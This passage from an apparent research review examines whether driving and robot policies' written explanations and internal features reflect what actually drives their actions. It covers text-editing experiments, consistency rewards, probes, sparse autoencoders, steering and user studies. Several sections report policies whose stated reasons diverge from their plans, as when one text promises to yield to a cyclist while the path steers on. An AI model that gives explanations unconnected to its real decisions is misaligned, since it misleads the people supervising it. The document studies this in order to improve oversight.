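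Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text depends on the scene by erasing the object that a model's text had named as important and having the model produce new text and a new path. The new text did not mention the erased object as present or relevant. This result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy, because a network that merely described the picture would pass. The new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text had given a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. After the researchers erased the truck, the new text described a nudge to the left for another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not report how common they were.

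### "Depicts depicts depicts"

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests at Uber in *VLADriveBench*, using the CARLA driving simulator. As a control, they removed each model's own text and put it back with the same editing software, and the path did not change.

Before any editing, when ORION's text called for acceleration at low speed, its planned action agreed 96.5% of the time. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance that the car planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, a reduction of 0.429 metres. Replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over nearly doubled the reduction, to 0.846 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but apparently through patterns unrelated to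 the meaning of the sentences.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, text about a car in the way left it 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds, and text about a pedestrian left it 14.9 metres behind. On another route, it got stuck in all four runs while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. This is good evidence that the imaginary obstacles in the text were keeping the car stuck, and an engineer could have found the fault by reading the text.

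These effects may be smaller on a real road. Alpamayo learned from real video, so it probably interpreted the simulator's images less well and relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. They also found that the text's influence depends on how clearly an obstacle stands out in the images.

The older Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same way but three to five times more weakly. Manalu and colleagues report that the R1 they tested had learned only from examples, whereas version 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the difference, which is plausible. But version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

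### Driving without looking

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against stated reasoning. They trained versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 driving scenes, leaving out different kinds of information, and scored the models' planned paths over three seconds.

| Available to the policy | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.56 |
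| Images, motion and route, without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 |
| Images, with written reasoning | 54.56 |

Removing either the reasoning or the camera input made no difference. The policies depended on the car's recent motion and route, which they received as text. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the policies don't use it to produce the plan.

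They also edited the reasoning of an already trained policy. The study includes this test, although Manalu and colleagues describe it as lacking one. When they inserted a contradictory decision from another scene, the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. When they instead mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, the stated reasoning supported the correct turn but the path went the other way in every case they inspected.

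This is convincing evidence about these policies, but the task made reasons almost unnecessary. A car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be in three seconds, so a policy without cameras could score 92.92 using the same shortcut as the imitation policies that relied on their own past motion. When a policy can do well without seeing the road, a written description of the road adds little. Alpamayo-1.5's response to changed text suggests that the separation between reasons and plans is common but not inevitable.

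Correct answers about traffic are not evidence that a policy acts for good reasons either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them driving VLAs, on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. The models' scores on the questions had no statistical relation to the accuracy of the paths they planned in altered scenes. Training for driving also appeared to weaken the ability to answer the questions, as driving VLAs scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models built on the same language network.

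### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to train for faithful text directly. Their policy first describes the scene, then gives a justification, then names a manoeuvre and finally plans a path. They trained a second model, which they call Pinocchio, to check five links in this chain:

- Does the description fit the picture?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
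- Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- Does the path fit the justification?

The last question catches paths that technically perform the named manoeuvre but make no sense given the reason. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward was roughly

−path error + log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log c₅

where each c is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a link is consistent. A c of 1 costs nothing, while a c near 0 costs a lot, so a single bad link can spoil an otherwise good output.

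On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of this policy's outputs, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for matching the reasoning of human experts. Its path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. However, Google's Gemini model both labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the links in a sample of 100 outputs, but some of the gain may still reflect biases specific to Gemini.

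The researchers also used Gemini to add fires, falling cyclists and other hazards to 66 pictures. They counted how often the text and the path both responded properly and the text gave the right reason for the path. Their policy managed this in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five successes against three. More importantly, every policy failed on more than 90% of the pictures. In one picture with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would yield, but its path steered without slowing down.

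### What a consistency check can prove

Foutter and colleagues also sketch a proof that consistency is necessary for a strict kind of faithfulness. In their definition, each step depends only on the one before, so the action comes only from the text. If a perfect judge finds an inconsistent link between steps, the policy is not faithful in this sense.

A consistent story does not show that the stated reasons drove the action, because a policy can plan its path directly from the images and produce the story alongside. Beside the van, the shadow-braking car might produce "A van is parked at the kerb. Someone could step out from behind it. Slow down", and then brake. All five links are consistent, and the text would get full marks from Pinocchio and from most passengers, even though the braking came mostly from the shadow.

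Even the proof of necessity assumes that if a step depends on the text before it, the step will also make sense given that text. ORION makes this assumption look doubtful. A policy could learn to use "clear weather" as a signal to brake. Its action would depend entirely on the text, but a judge would still call the link inconsistent. The proof therefore covers only policies that use words with their ordinary meanings.

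The definition is also too strict for any practical car to meet. The part of the policy that plans the path needs more than the text, because the word "yield" doesn't specify where the lane goes. A more realistic requirement would be that changing the stated reason changes the path in the direction the words imply, and that changing what prompted the reason in the scene changes the text.

### The case for having the text anyway

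Having a policy state its reasons may be worthwhile for the improvement in driving alone. On difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an average error of 0.868 metres for the model with written reasons and 0.994 metres for one trained only on paths, a 12% improvement (counting only the best of each model's six attempts). In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. But a model that learned brief labels for its manoeuvres, without reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement in error did not require stated reasons.

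In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) compared the same trained Alpamayo-R1 with and without its text. Its path error averaged 11.8% lower when it could generate the text, which suggests that the text helps during the drive and not only during training. However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their method changed both the reasoning and the number of tokens the model could generate. A model that has always produced a sentence before its path might also plan worse without one because the situation is unfamiliar.

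A change in the text can also indicate a change in the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images of 1,996 scenes and compared the model's outputs before and after. When the text changed in any way, the path moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the text stayed exactly the same, or roughly 2.7 metres per point compared with 0.5. They report these distances as 21.8 and 4.1 metres, which combine all 64 points of the path.

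This is a correlation, since bad images can disturb both the text and the path, but a change in the text could still serve as a warning if it came in time and mainly when the path was wrong. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but increased the path error by only 0.05 metres, so many of the warnings would have been false alarms. The experiment also compared each damaged image with a clean copy of the same scene, which a car driving into fog does not have. A monitor in the car would need to compare the text with something else, such as the explanation from a moment earlier, but the explanation may also change because the traffic light has changed.

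## Reading the network's internal representations

A policy's written explanation can omit what caused the car's action, but that cause must have passed through the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular scene. Unlike activations, the network's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers read activations in three main ways. Probes test for information that an engineer has specified in advance, while sparse autoencoders find features without being given a list. The third way is to strengthen a feature (steering) or switch it off (ablation) and see whether the action changes. Only this third way can show that the policy uses what the researcher has found.

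### Three units in the shadow-braking car

Suppose one layer of the shadow-braking car has three units. Let m = min(1, 4s) be the effect of the shadow, v the nearness of the van, and p a number that is 1 when a pedestrian is in view and 0 otherwise. The units compute

h₁ = m + v, h₂ = m − v, h₃ = p

and the next layer turns them into braking:

b = 1.5h₁ + 1.2h₂ = 2.7m + 0.3v

This is the same rule as before, but no single unit represents only the shadow or only the van. Real networks mix information in the same way, so interpreting them one unit at a time can be misleading.

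A probe is a simple classifier that an engineer trains on the activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe for pedestrians computes

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

where h is the list of activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to match labels. Here the probe would be right every time, because h₃ gives the answer. But h₃ does not appear in the braking formula, so the car would not slow down for the pedestrian. Decoding information successfully does not establish that a model uses it, as *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) points out.

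Real models also fail to use information they contain. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of simulated street pictures that were identical except for one pedestrian, 5 to 50 metres away. For each distance, they trained probes on 800 pictures and tested them on 100 from a virtual town not used in training. By the later layers of the image encoders, the probes detected the pedestrian almost perfectly, although objects were generally harder to detect at greater distances. Yet for some of the visual concepts tested, the models answered questions wrongly even when a probe could find the right answer in their activations.

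An engineer can use this difference to decide what to repair. If the probe also fails, the image encoder is a likely cause, but if the probe succeeds, the fault is probably later in the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports the second case in robot policies, where probes were over 99% accurate and the problem was in the part that produces actions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

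A large enough probe can learn the task itself. If an engineer attached one directly to the camera image, it would be a pedestrian detector and would reveal nothing about the policy. Probes should therefore be small, and an engineer should compare them with probes trained on the raw input. An engineer can also examine the activations without training a probe. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) feeds the activations from each layer of a driving model into the model's own planner, which shows what the planner can produce from them.

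In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used small probes to look for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had learned to play through reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of what its moves would do.

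For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". Since the agent keeps 32 numbers per square in each layer, a probe needed only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, even when those were also given the neighbouring squares.

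The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

They then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size instead. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

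| Layer changed | Walking, probe weights | Walking, random | Pushing, probe weights | Pushing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans, but the random changes used as a control often worked too. Their success varied widely between the five sets of random numbers (the standard deviation for walking was over 30 percentage points in every layer), so a researcher who tried only one set could have reached a very different conclusion. Sokoban is also much simpler than a street, and this agent received a symbolic board rather than a picture.

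### Predictions that came too late

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods in simulation to driving policies that receive a map and the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. The probes predicted which cell of a grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

The policies' activations predicted other vehicles' movements better than the raw input did, but mostly for simple movements such as driving straight on. In near-collisions, the activations often did not correctly predict the dangerous vehicle's movement until it was too late. A developer could respond by adding training recordings of vehicles cutting in.

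When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the policy's plan moved towards a safer path. However, they read that plan with another probe, so the experiment shows only that the internal prediction influences the internal plan. This is weaker evidence than showing that the correction makes the car avoid a crash.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of many, without labels. An encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths z, and a table of directions D, one per feature, turns them back into approximate activations Dz. Training minimises

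‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, adding a term to revive features that never become active.

In the shadow-braking car, the autoencoder might learn the direction (1, 1, 0) for the shadow and (1, −1, 0) for the van. When the car is beside the van, the activations are (2, 0, 0), the sum of the two directions. If an engineer switches off the shadow feature, (1, −1, 0) remains and the braking falls to 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, just as it does when the shadow is erased from the picture.

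But if the van and the shadow always appear together in the training recordings, one feature in the direction (1, 0, 0) can describe every scene, and the penalty is lower for one feature than for two. The engineer looks at the scenes where this feature is strongest, sees a van in each and names it "parked van". Switching it off reduces the braking from 3.0 to 0. The test correctly shows that the feature affects the braking, but because the feature's name is wrong, the engineer blames the van.

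### Naming a feature from fifty scenes

Researchers usually name features by looking at the scenes that activate them most. Gagvani and colleagues trained autoencoders on a single-camera planner and found four groups of features that tended to be active together. They gave each group a name, such as slow driving straight ahead, based on the most common route instruction and the typical speed in the 50 scenes that activated it most.

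The groups identified the route instruction correctly in 98.3% of scenes. The planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive. The instruction and the car's recent motion accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features, with no contribution from the picture.

*Driving the Wrong Way* adds heatmaps of the camera image to help name features, but warns that they can mislead, for example when a feature represents lighting or the car's own speed. It also found that a feature for "car ahead" affected a planner's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. Someone naming the feature from this effect might have called it "red light".

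A better test is to name a feature first, then check that name on new, labelled scenes. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, measured how accurately single features marked the image areas containing cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. They used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. Even the best method averaged about 0.35. If precision and recall were equal, roughly two thirds of the area a feature marked would be wrong.

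An autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately does not necessarily learn meaningful features. In Tao and colleagues' tests, one type of autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than another but matched the named objects better. An autoencoder can also score well on reconstruction even when information the policy needs has been lost. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot policies in which this happened when activations were averaged across tokens.

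Features also depend on the training run. A second autoencoder, trained on other recordings or from a different random start, may divide the same activations differently. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* notes that autoencoders trained on separate models each have their own set of features, which makes them hard to compare. An engineer who finds a worrying feature should therefore train another autoencoder and see whether the feature appears again.

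### Switching features off in driving models

*Driving the Wrong Way* reports the largest improvement from ablation. Switching off three features in a planner called GTRS raised the overall score of its planned paths from 0.496 to 0.593 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner became more cautious.

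Part of the gain only made up for damage the autoencoder had done. The planner scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, so the improvement over the original was 0.069 rather than 0.096. The researchers chose the three features for their influence on the scores rather than for what they represent, so the result repairs the planner more than it explains its decisions.

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether a feature's response to a picture predicts its effect on driving. They edited pictures to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. They then strengthened those features one at a time. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the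 effect. An engineer therefore can't infer much about whether a feature makes the car stop from seeing it respond to a stop sign.

Tao and colleagues prevented simulated collisions in two scenes, one by strengthening a feature associated with cars and the other by removing one associated with roads. They chose both scenes and searched for effective edits on those same scenes. The edits were large, at 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the original activations, and each test covered a single four-second plan with no replanning. The same edits might be useless or harmful on another street.

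### Lowering a robot arm

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robot policies without an autoencoder. In some layers of a VLA, each unit adds its own fixed list of numbers to the network's running result whenever it is active. The researchers checked which words each list makes more likely, and grouped units whose words suggested, for example, "slow" or "up". They then steered the robot by overwriting those units' activations with a fixed number α:

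new activation = α for the chosen units, unchanged for the rest

In simulation, they tested a policy called OpenVLA on ten tasks. Activating "fast" units produced movements 27.7% larger on average than activating "slow" ones.

They also used a real UR5 robot arm, controlled by the policy π₀-FAST. They first trained the policy on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, some with the toy lifted high and some low. Over ten runs of each kind, activating "low" units gave the lowest paths and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" units made little difference, perhaps because the arm already lifted the toy high. In a second test, on speed, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while a computer recorded what the steered policy would have done, so only the height test measured how steering affects physical movement.

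Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a unit's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Steering can also interfere with the task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering at a fixed strength made a robot arm move higher but often fail at its task, whereas adjusting the strength during the movement let it finish.

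A more basic limit is that forcing "slow" units to a high value shows only that they can slow the arm. It doesn't explain why the arm slowed by itself, since the units may have been inactive then. To find the cause, an engineer has to reduce each feature that was active at that moment to its usual level and see whether the arm still slows.

### What engineers can use now

Among these studies, only Häon and colleagues' moved a real machine, a robot arm. The driving studies used simulators or recorded drives.

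Engineers can still use these methods to look for faults, because they can test each suspicion before changing anything. *Driving the Wrong Way* found that removing the rear camera's image from another planner, iPAD, did not change its features. A developer who had assumed that iPAD used this image to track traffic behind the car could check the finding by covering the camera and comparing the planned paths.

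An investigator would need the manufacturer to hand over the autoencoder and the labelled scenes used to check its feature names, as well as the recordings and the network that any rerun requires. Someone independent would then have to ablate the feature in the accident scene and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Without that comparison, a manufacturer could present almost any feature as the cause, since a large enough change to the activations will usually alter the path.

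Passengers cannot run these tests, so someone would have to check a feature's name and effect before a car showed them the feature as a reason.

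## Testing whether an explanation helps the people who use it

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who gets it. A safety driver might read "Braking mostly for the shadow on the road, slightly for the van" and still not expect the car to brake for the next shadow. The only way to find out whether an explanation helps is to test it on people.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation. In the most convincing and most expensive, real users do their real task, such as safety drivers supervising a car on a test route. In the second, which is cheaper, people who may be members of the public do a simplified task, such as watching clips and predicting whether the car will brake. In the cheapest, researchers test no people and score the explanation by a formal measure, such as the number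 of questions in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last level suits mainly the kinds of explanation that have already helped people in experiments, since a short tree is a good sign only if people find short trees easier to use.

Researchers can test explanations on simplified tasks by asking people to choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to alter that output. Choosing between explanations is the easiest test to run and probably the least informative. In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers compared two models' descriptions of traffic scenes and picked the one they found more useful, accurate and trustworthy. Their choices show which descriptions drivers prefer, but not whether those descriptions would help them make decisions.

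Many researchers do not test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included a test of the method on people. The true share must be higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for such tests. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five.

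Their closer look at the 253 papers is more reliable but not much more encouraging. In 109 of them, the abstract used such a phrase but the researchers had not tested the method on anyone. Another 128 papers did test the method on people, but 13 of these did not report how many took part. Some of the 128 only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an explanation that contained grammatical errors.

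### Setting up the study

A researcher first has to choose the decision that the explanation should improve, such as whether a safety driver takes over. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out two mistakes at this stage that would make the experiment uninformative. If people can work out the answer without the explanation, they don't need to read it. And if the system is nearly always right, people who accept all its decisions will do well whatever they read. The clips must therefore show the system making plenty of errors, even though this probably makes participants more suspicious than they would be on the road.

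The participants should resemble the real users. Suh and colleagues found that college students often stood in for pilots, doctors and other experts. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) instead recruited qualified ship's officers to supervise a system that steers ships away from collisions. The officers liked seeing the chosen manoeuvre compared with alternatives, though not in every situation. But these findings come from a questionnaire, and the researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm may fade with time.

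There should also be a control group that sees an uninformative message of the same length. For the shadow-braking car, it could be "Braking because the driving system has chosen to reduce the speed here," which has 12 words, like the faithful message. A control group that sees no message is not enough, because almost anything on the screen may be reassuring. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which buttons that supposedly regulated social media content made users feel more in control and more trusting, although the control was an illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones.

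*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a slightly different control, a real explanation taken from another case. The task was to judge how large a model's error was. Judgements were right 45.0% of the time without any explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Without the control, the researchers might have credited the rise in confidence to what the explanations said. In driving, an explanation from another scene would often be visibly wrong, so an empty message is usually the better control.

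Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people. If even those do not help, the task may be at fault.

### Predictions, trust and reliance

Researchers can measure people's mental models, their ideas of how a system behaves and when it fails, by showing them video clips and asking them to predict what the system will do next. The most useful clips are those for which different mental models lead to different predictions. For example, a clip of a dark shadow with no van would separate people who understand that the car brakes for shadows from people who think it brakes for vans. A prediction is correct if it matches what the car actually does, even if that is the wrong way to drive.

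Researchers can also ask people to explain the system in their own words. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) sorted 363 such explanations by the reasoning behind them. In most, people considered the costs and trade-offs that the robot faced, while in others they just expected it to repeat what it had done in earlier demonstrations. People who reason the second way may predict the robot's behavior well in familiar situations but badly in new ones.

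Trust and reliance need separate measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to give the system the benefit of the doubt, and reliance as a willingness to depend on it. It measured reliance by asking people and counting how often they used the system's predictions. A driver over-relies on a car by letting it continue when it is about to make a mistake, and under-relies on it by intervening when it is driving properly. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so a single reliance score is not very useful.

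*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes a study in which 18 people watched trained agents play the maze game Amidar, with or without explanations. On a questionnaire, trust averaged 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.6 without. The abstract reports a statistically significant increase, but the results section reports that the increase was not significant, with a p-value of 0.058. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12.

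People with explanations were significantly more willing to accept the system (4.02 against 2.67) but hardly any better at predicting how well the agents would play. They had also received about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others. Every statement on the questionnaires was positive, so people who tend to agree with statements would have scored high. Greater trust in an agent that may have memorised its moves is an improvement only if people also know when it will fail.

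### Two hundred clips

In a hypothetical test, a supervisor watches 200 clips of a car driving and decides in each whether to intervene. The car is about to make a serious error in 20 of them. The supervisor goes through one set without explanations and an equally difficult set with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions when an error was imminent (20 clips) | 12 | 10 |
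| Needless interventions (180 clips) | 18 | 9 |
| Correct decisions | 174 (87%) | 181 (90.5%) |
| Missed errors | 8 | 10 |

The developer could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 87% to 90.5%. But over-reliance rose too, from 8 of the 20 errors (40%) to 10 (50%). Accuracy improved only because the 180 harmless clips far outnumber the 20 errors.

Whether the explanations are worth having depends on the cost of each mistake. If a missed error costs k times as much as a needless intervention, the explanations do more harm than good when

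10k + 9 > 8k + 18

which means whenever k is above 4.5. A missed error that ends in a collision costs far more than that.

The answer also depends on how common errors are. If only one clip in 1,000 contained an error and the supervisor intervened at the same rates, the explanations would prevent about 500 needless interventions for each extra missed error, so the threshold for k would be about 500. A researcher should therefore report the rates of missed errors and needless interventions separately, so that others can apply them to their own roads. These rates would probably change if errors were rarer, however, because it is hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens.

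Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to act. Its measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of needless interventions)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 1.53. With them, it is z(0.5) − z(0.05) = 1.64. The supervisor has become only slightly better at recognising errors. The main effect of the explanations was to make the supervisor more reluctant to intervene, and a message such as "Relax, the car is usually right" might have done the same.

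One supervisor could also miss two more errors by chance. A real study needs many supervisors and as many clips with errors as possible, because only those clips measure over-reliance.

### A helper built to fail

Druce and colleagues used planted errors in the main user study of their DARPA project, which involved a small game made in StarCraft 2. The player had two groups of five marines to defend a base against waves of three enemies, and could hand one group over to an AI. Controlling both groups at once was hard, so a good helper was useful. But the researchers built the AI to fail in about a third of the waves by walking towards the enemies without attacking them. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines.

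People played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its actions in recorded games. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations, but there was no evidence of a significant improvement before them. Players got better at choosing when to use the AI, and some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI would not fail. The paper does not report how many people took part, and because the games after the explanations always came last, practice may account for some of the gain.

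Getting people this far took a lot of effort. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft, whose makers tune the computer opponents to behave sensibly. After a few failures, some decided that the "AI is terrible" and hardly wanted to use it, although it worked in two waves out of three. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. A safety driver used to human drivers might reject the explanation "mostly the shadow" for the same reason.

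Many players also treated the AI as a person. "It is scared of the big enemies", one said, and players read elaborate tactics into behaviour as simple as attacking the nearest enemy. *Grounding Insight* (2026) reports a similar habit in 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn. When an agent tried different actions to find which worked, observers often concluded that it was acting at random or not learning.

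Druce and colleagues had some success countering these ideas by showing clear examples of good and bad play. They also had players read the explanations aloud and say what they meant before exploring further on their own.

### Predict first, then look

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports less success at first. The Oregon State University researchers asked 124 people to predict 14 decisions by an agent that controlled a tank and chose which quarter of a map to attack. After each decision, some people saw a saliency map, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, some saw both, and some saw neither.

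Only the people who saw both explanations described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, the share of people who correctly predicted the agent's decision varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. Dodge and colleagues suggest choosing the measure by what the explanation is supposed to teach. For a safety driver, that measure has to be prediction, because being able to describe the policy is not enough to know when to stop the car.

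The team then changed what people did with the explanations by adapting the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the 1970s. For each decision, people first write down what they think should happen. They then watch what happens, give a reason for it, look at the explanation and note what they would change. Predicting first keeps them from simply accepting whatever the agent does.

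Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, compared people who followed this procedure with people who did not. Both groups looked for flaws in an agent's reasoning in another StarCraft game, and both had the same full explanation of that reasoning. The group with the procedure made 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the other group, and a larger share of their reports were correct. People who followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

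This result is much clearer than the one from comparing saliency maps with reward bars. An evaluator who shows people an explanation without giving them a method for using it may wrongly conclude that the explanation is useless. The procedure takes time, though, so it suits engineers, investigators and drivers in training better than people in a moving car.

### Agreeing with the AI when it is wrong

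Explanations helped people much less when they had to judge an AI's advice one case at a time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 1,626 people who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

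Earlier studies had a weakness that later work corrected: the AI was far more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score.

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. With the words behind the answer highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This resembles the supervisor's results in the invented example, except that here the two effects roughly cancelled out in the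 average.

People's opinions of the AI's help did not show whether explanations made them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best explanations, which a person had written, found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Yet the group that saw the explanations was not significantly more accurate.

On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have become warier of the AI after a few obvious errors.

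A simple way to report such results is to give the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not very well.

### Three explanations of the same drive

In Bansal's study, the advice was sometimes wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) kept the driving correct but made some of the explanations wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car in situations such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions that differed only in the message. The accurate message might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave a false reason, such as a cyclist, and the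 third also gave a false action, such as merging right.

| Rating after the video | Accurate | False reason | False action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

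People lost confidence in the driving even though it was identical in all three versions, and they lost more when the announced action would have caused an accident. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it may be reasonable, because a car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing might have a fault that later affects its driving.

The study probably overestimates how well people notice false explanations. Its participants could see the pedestrian on the screen, and they watched the same drive three times with different messages, so they could compare them. The study also had no version without a message, so its results do not show that accurate explanations are better than no explanation.

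### When people can check

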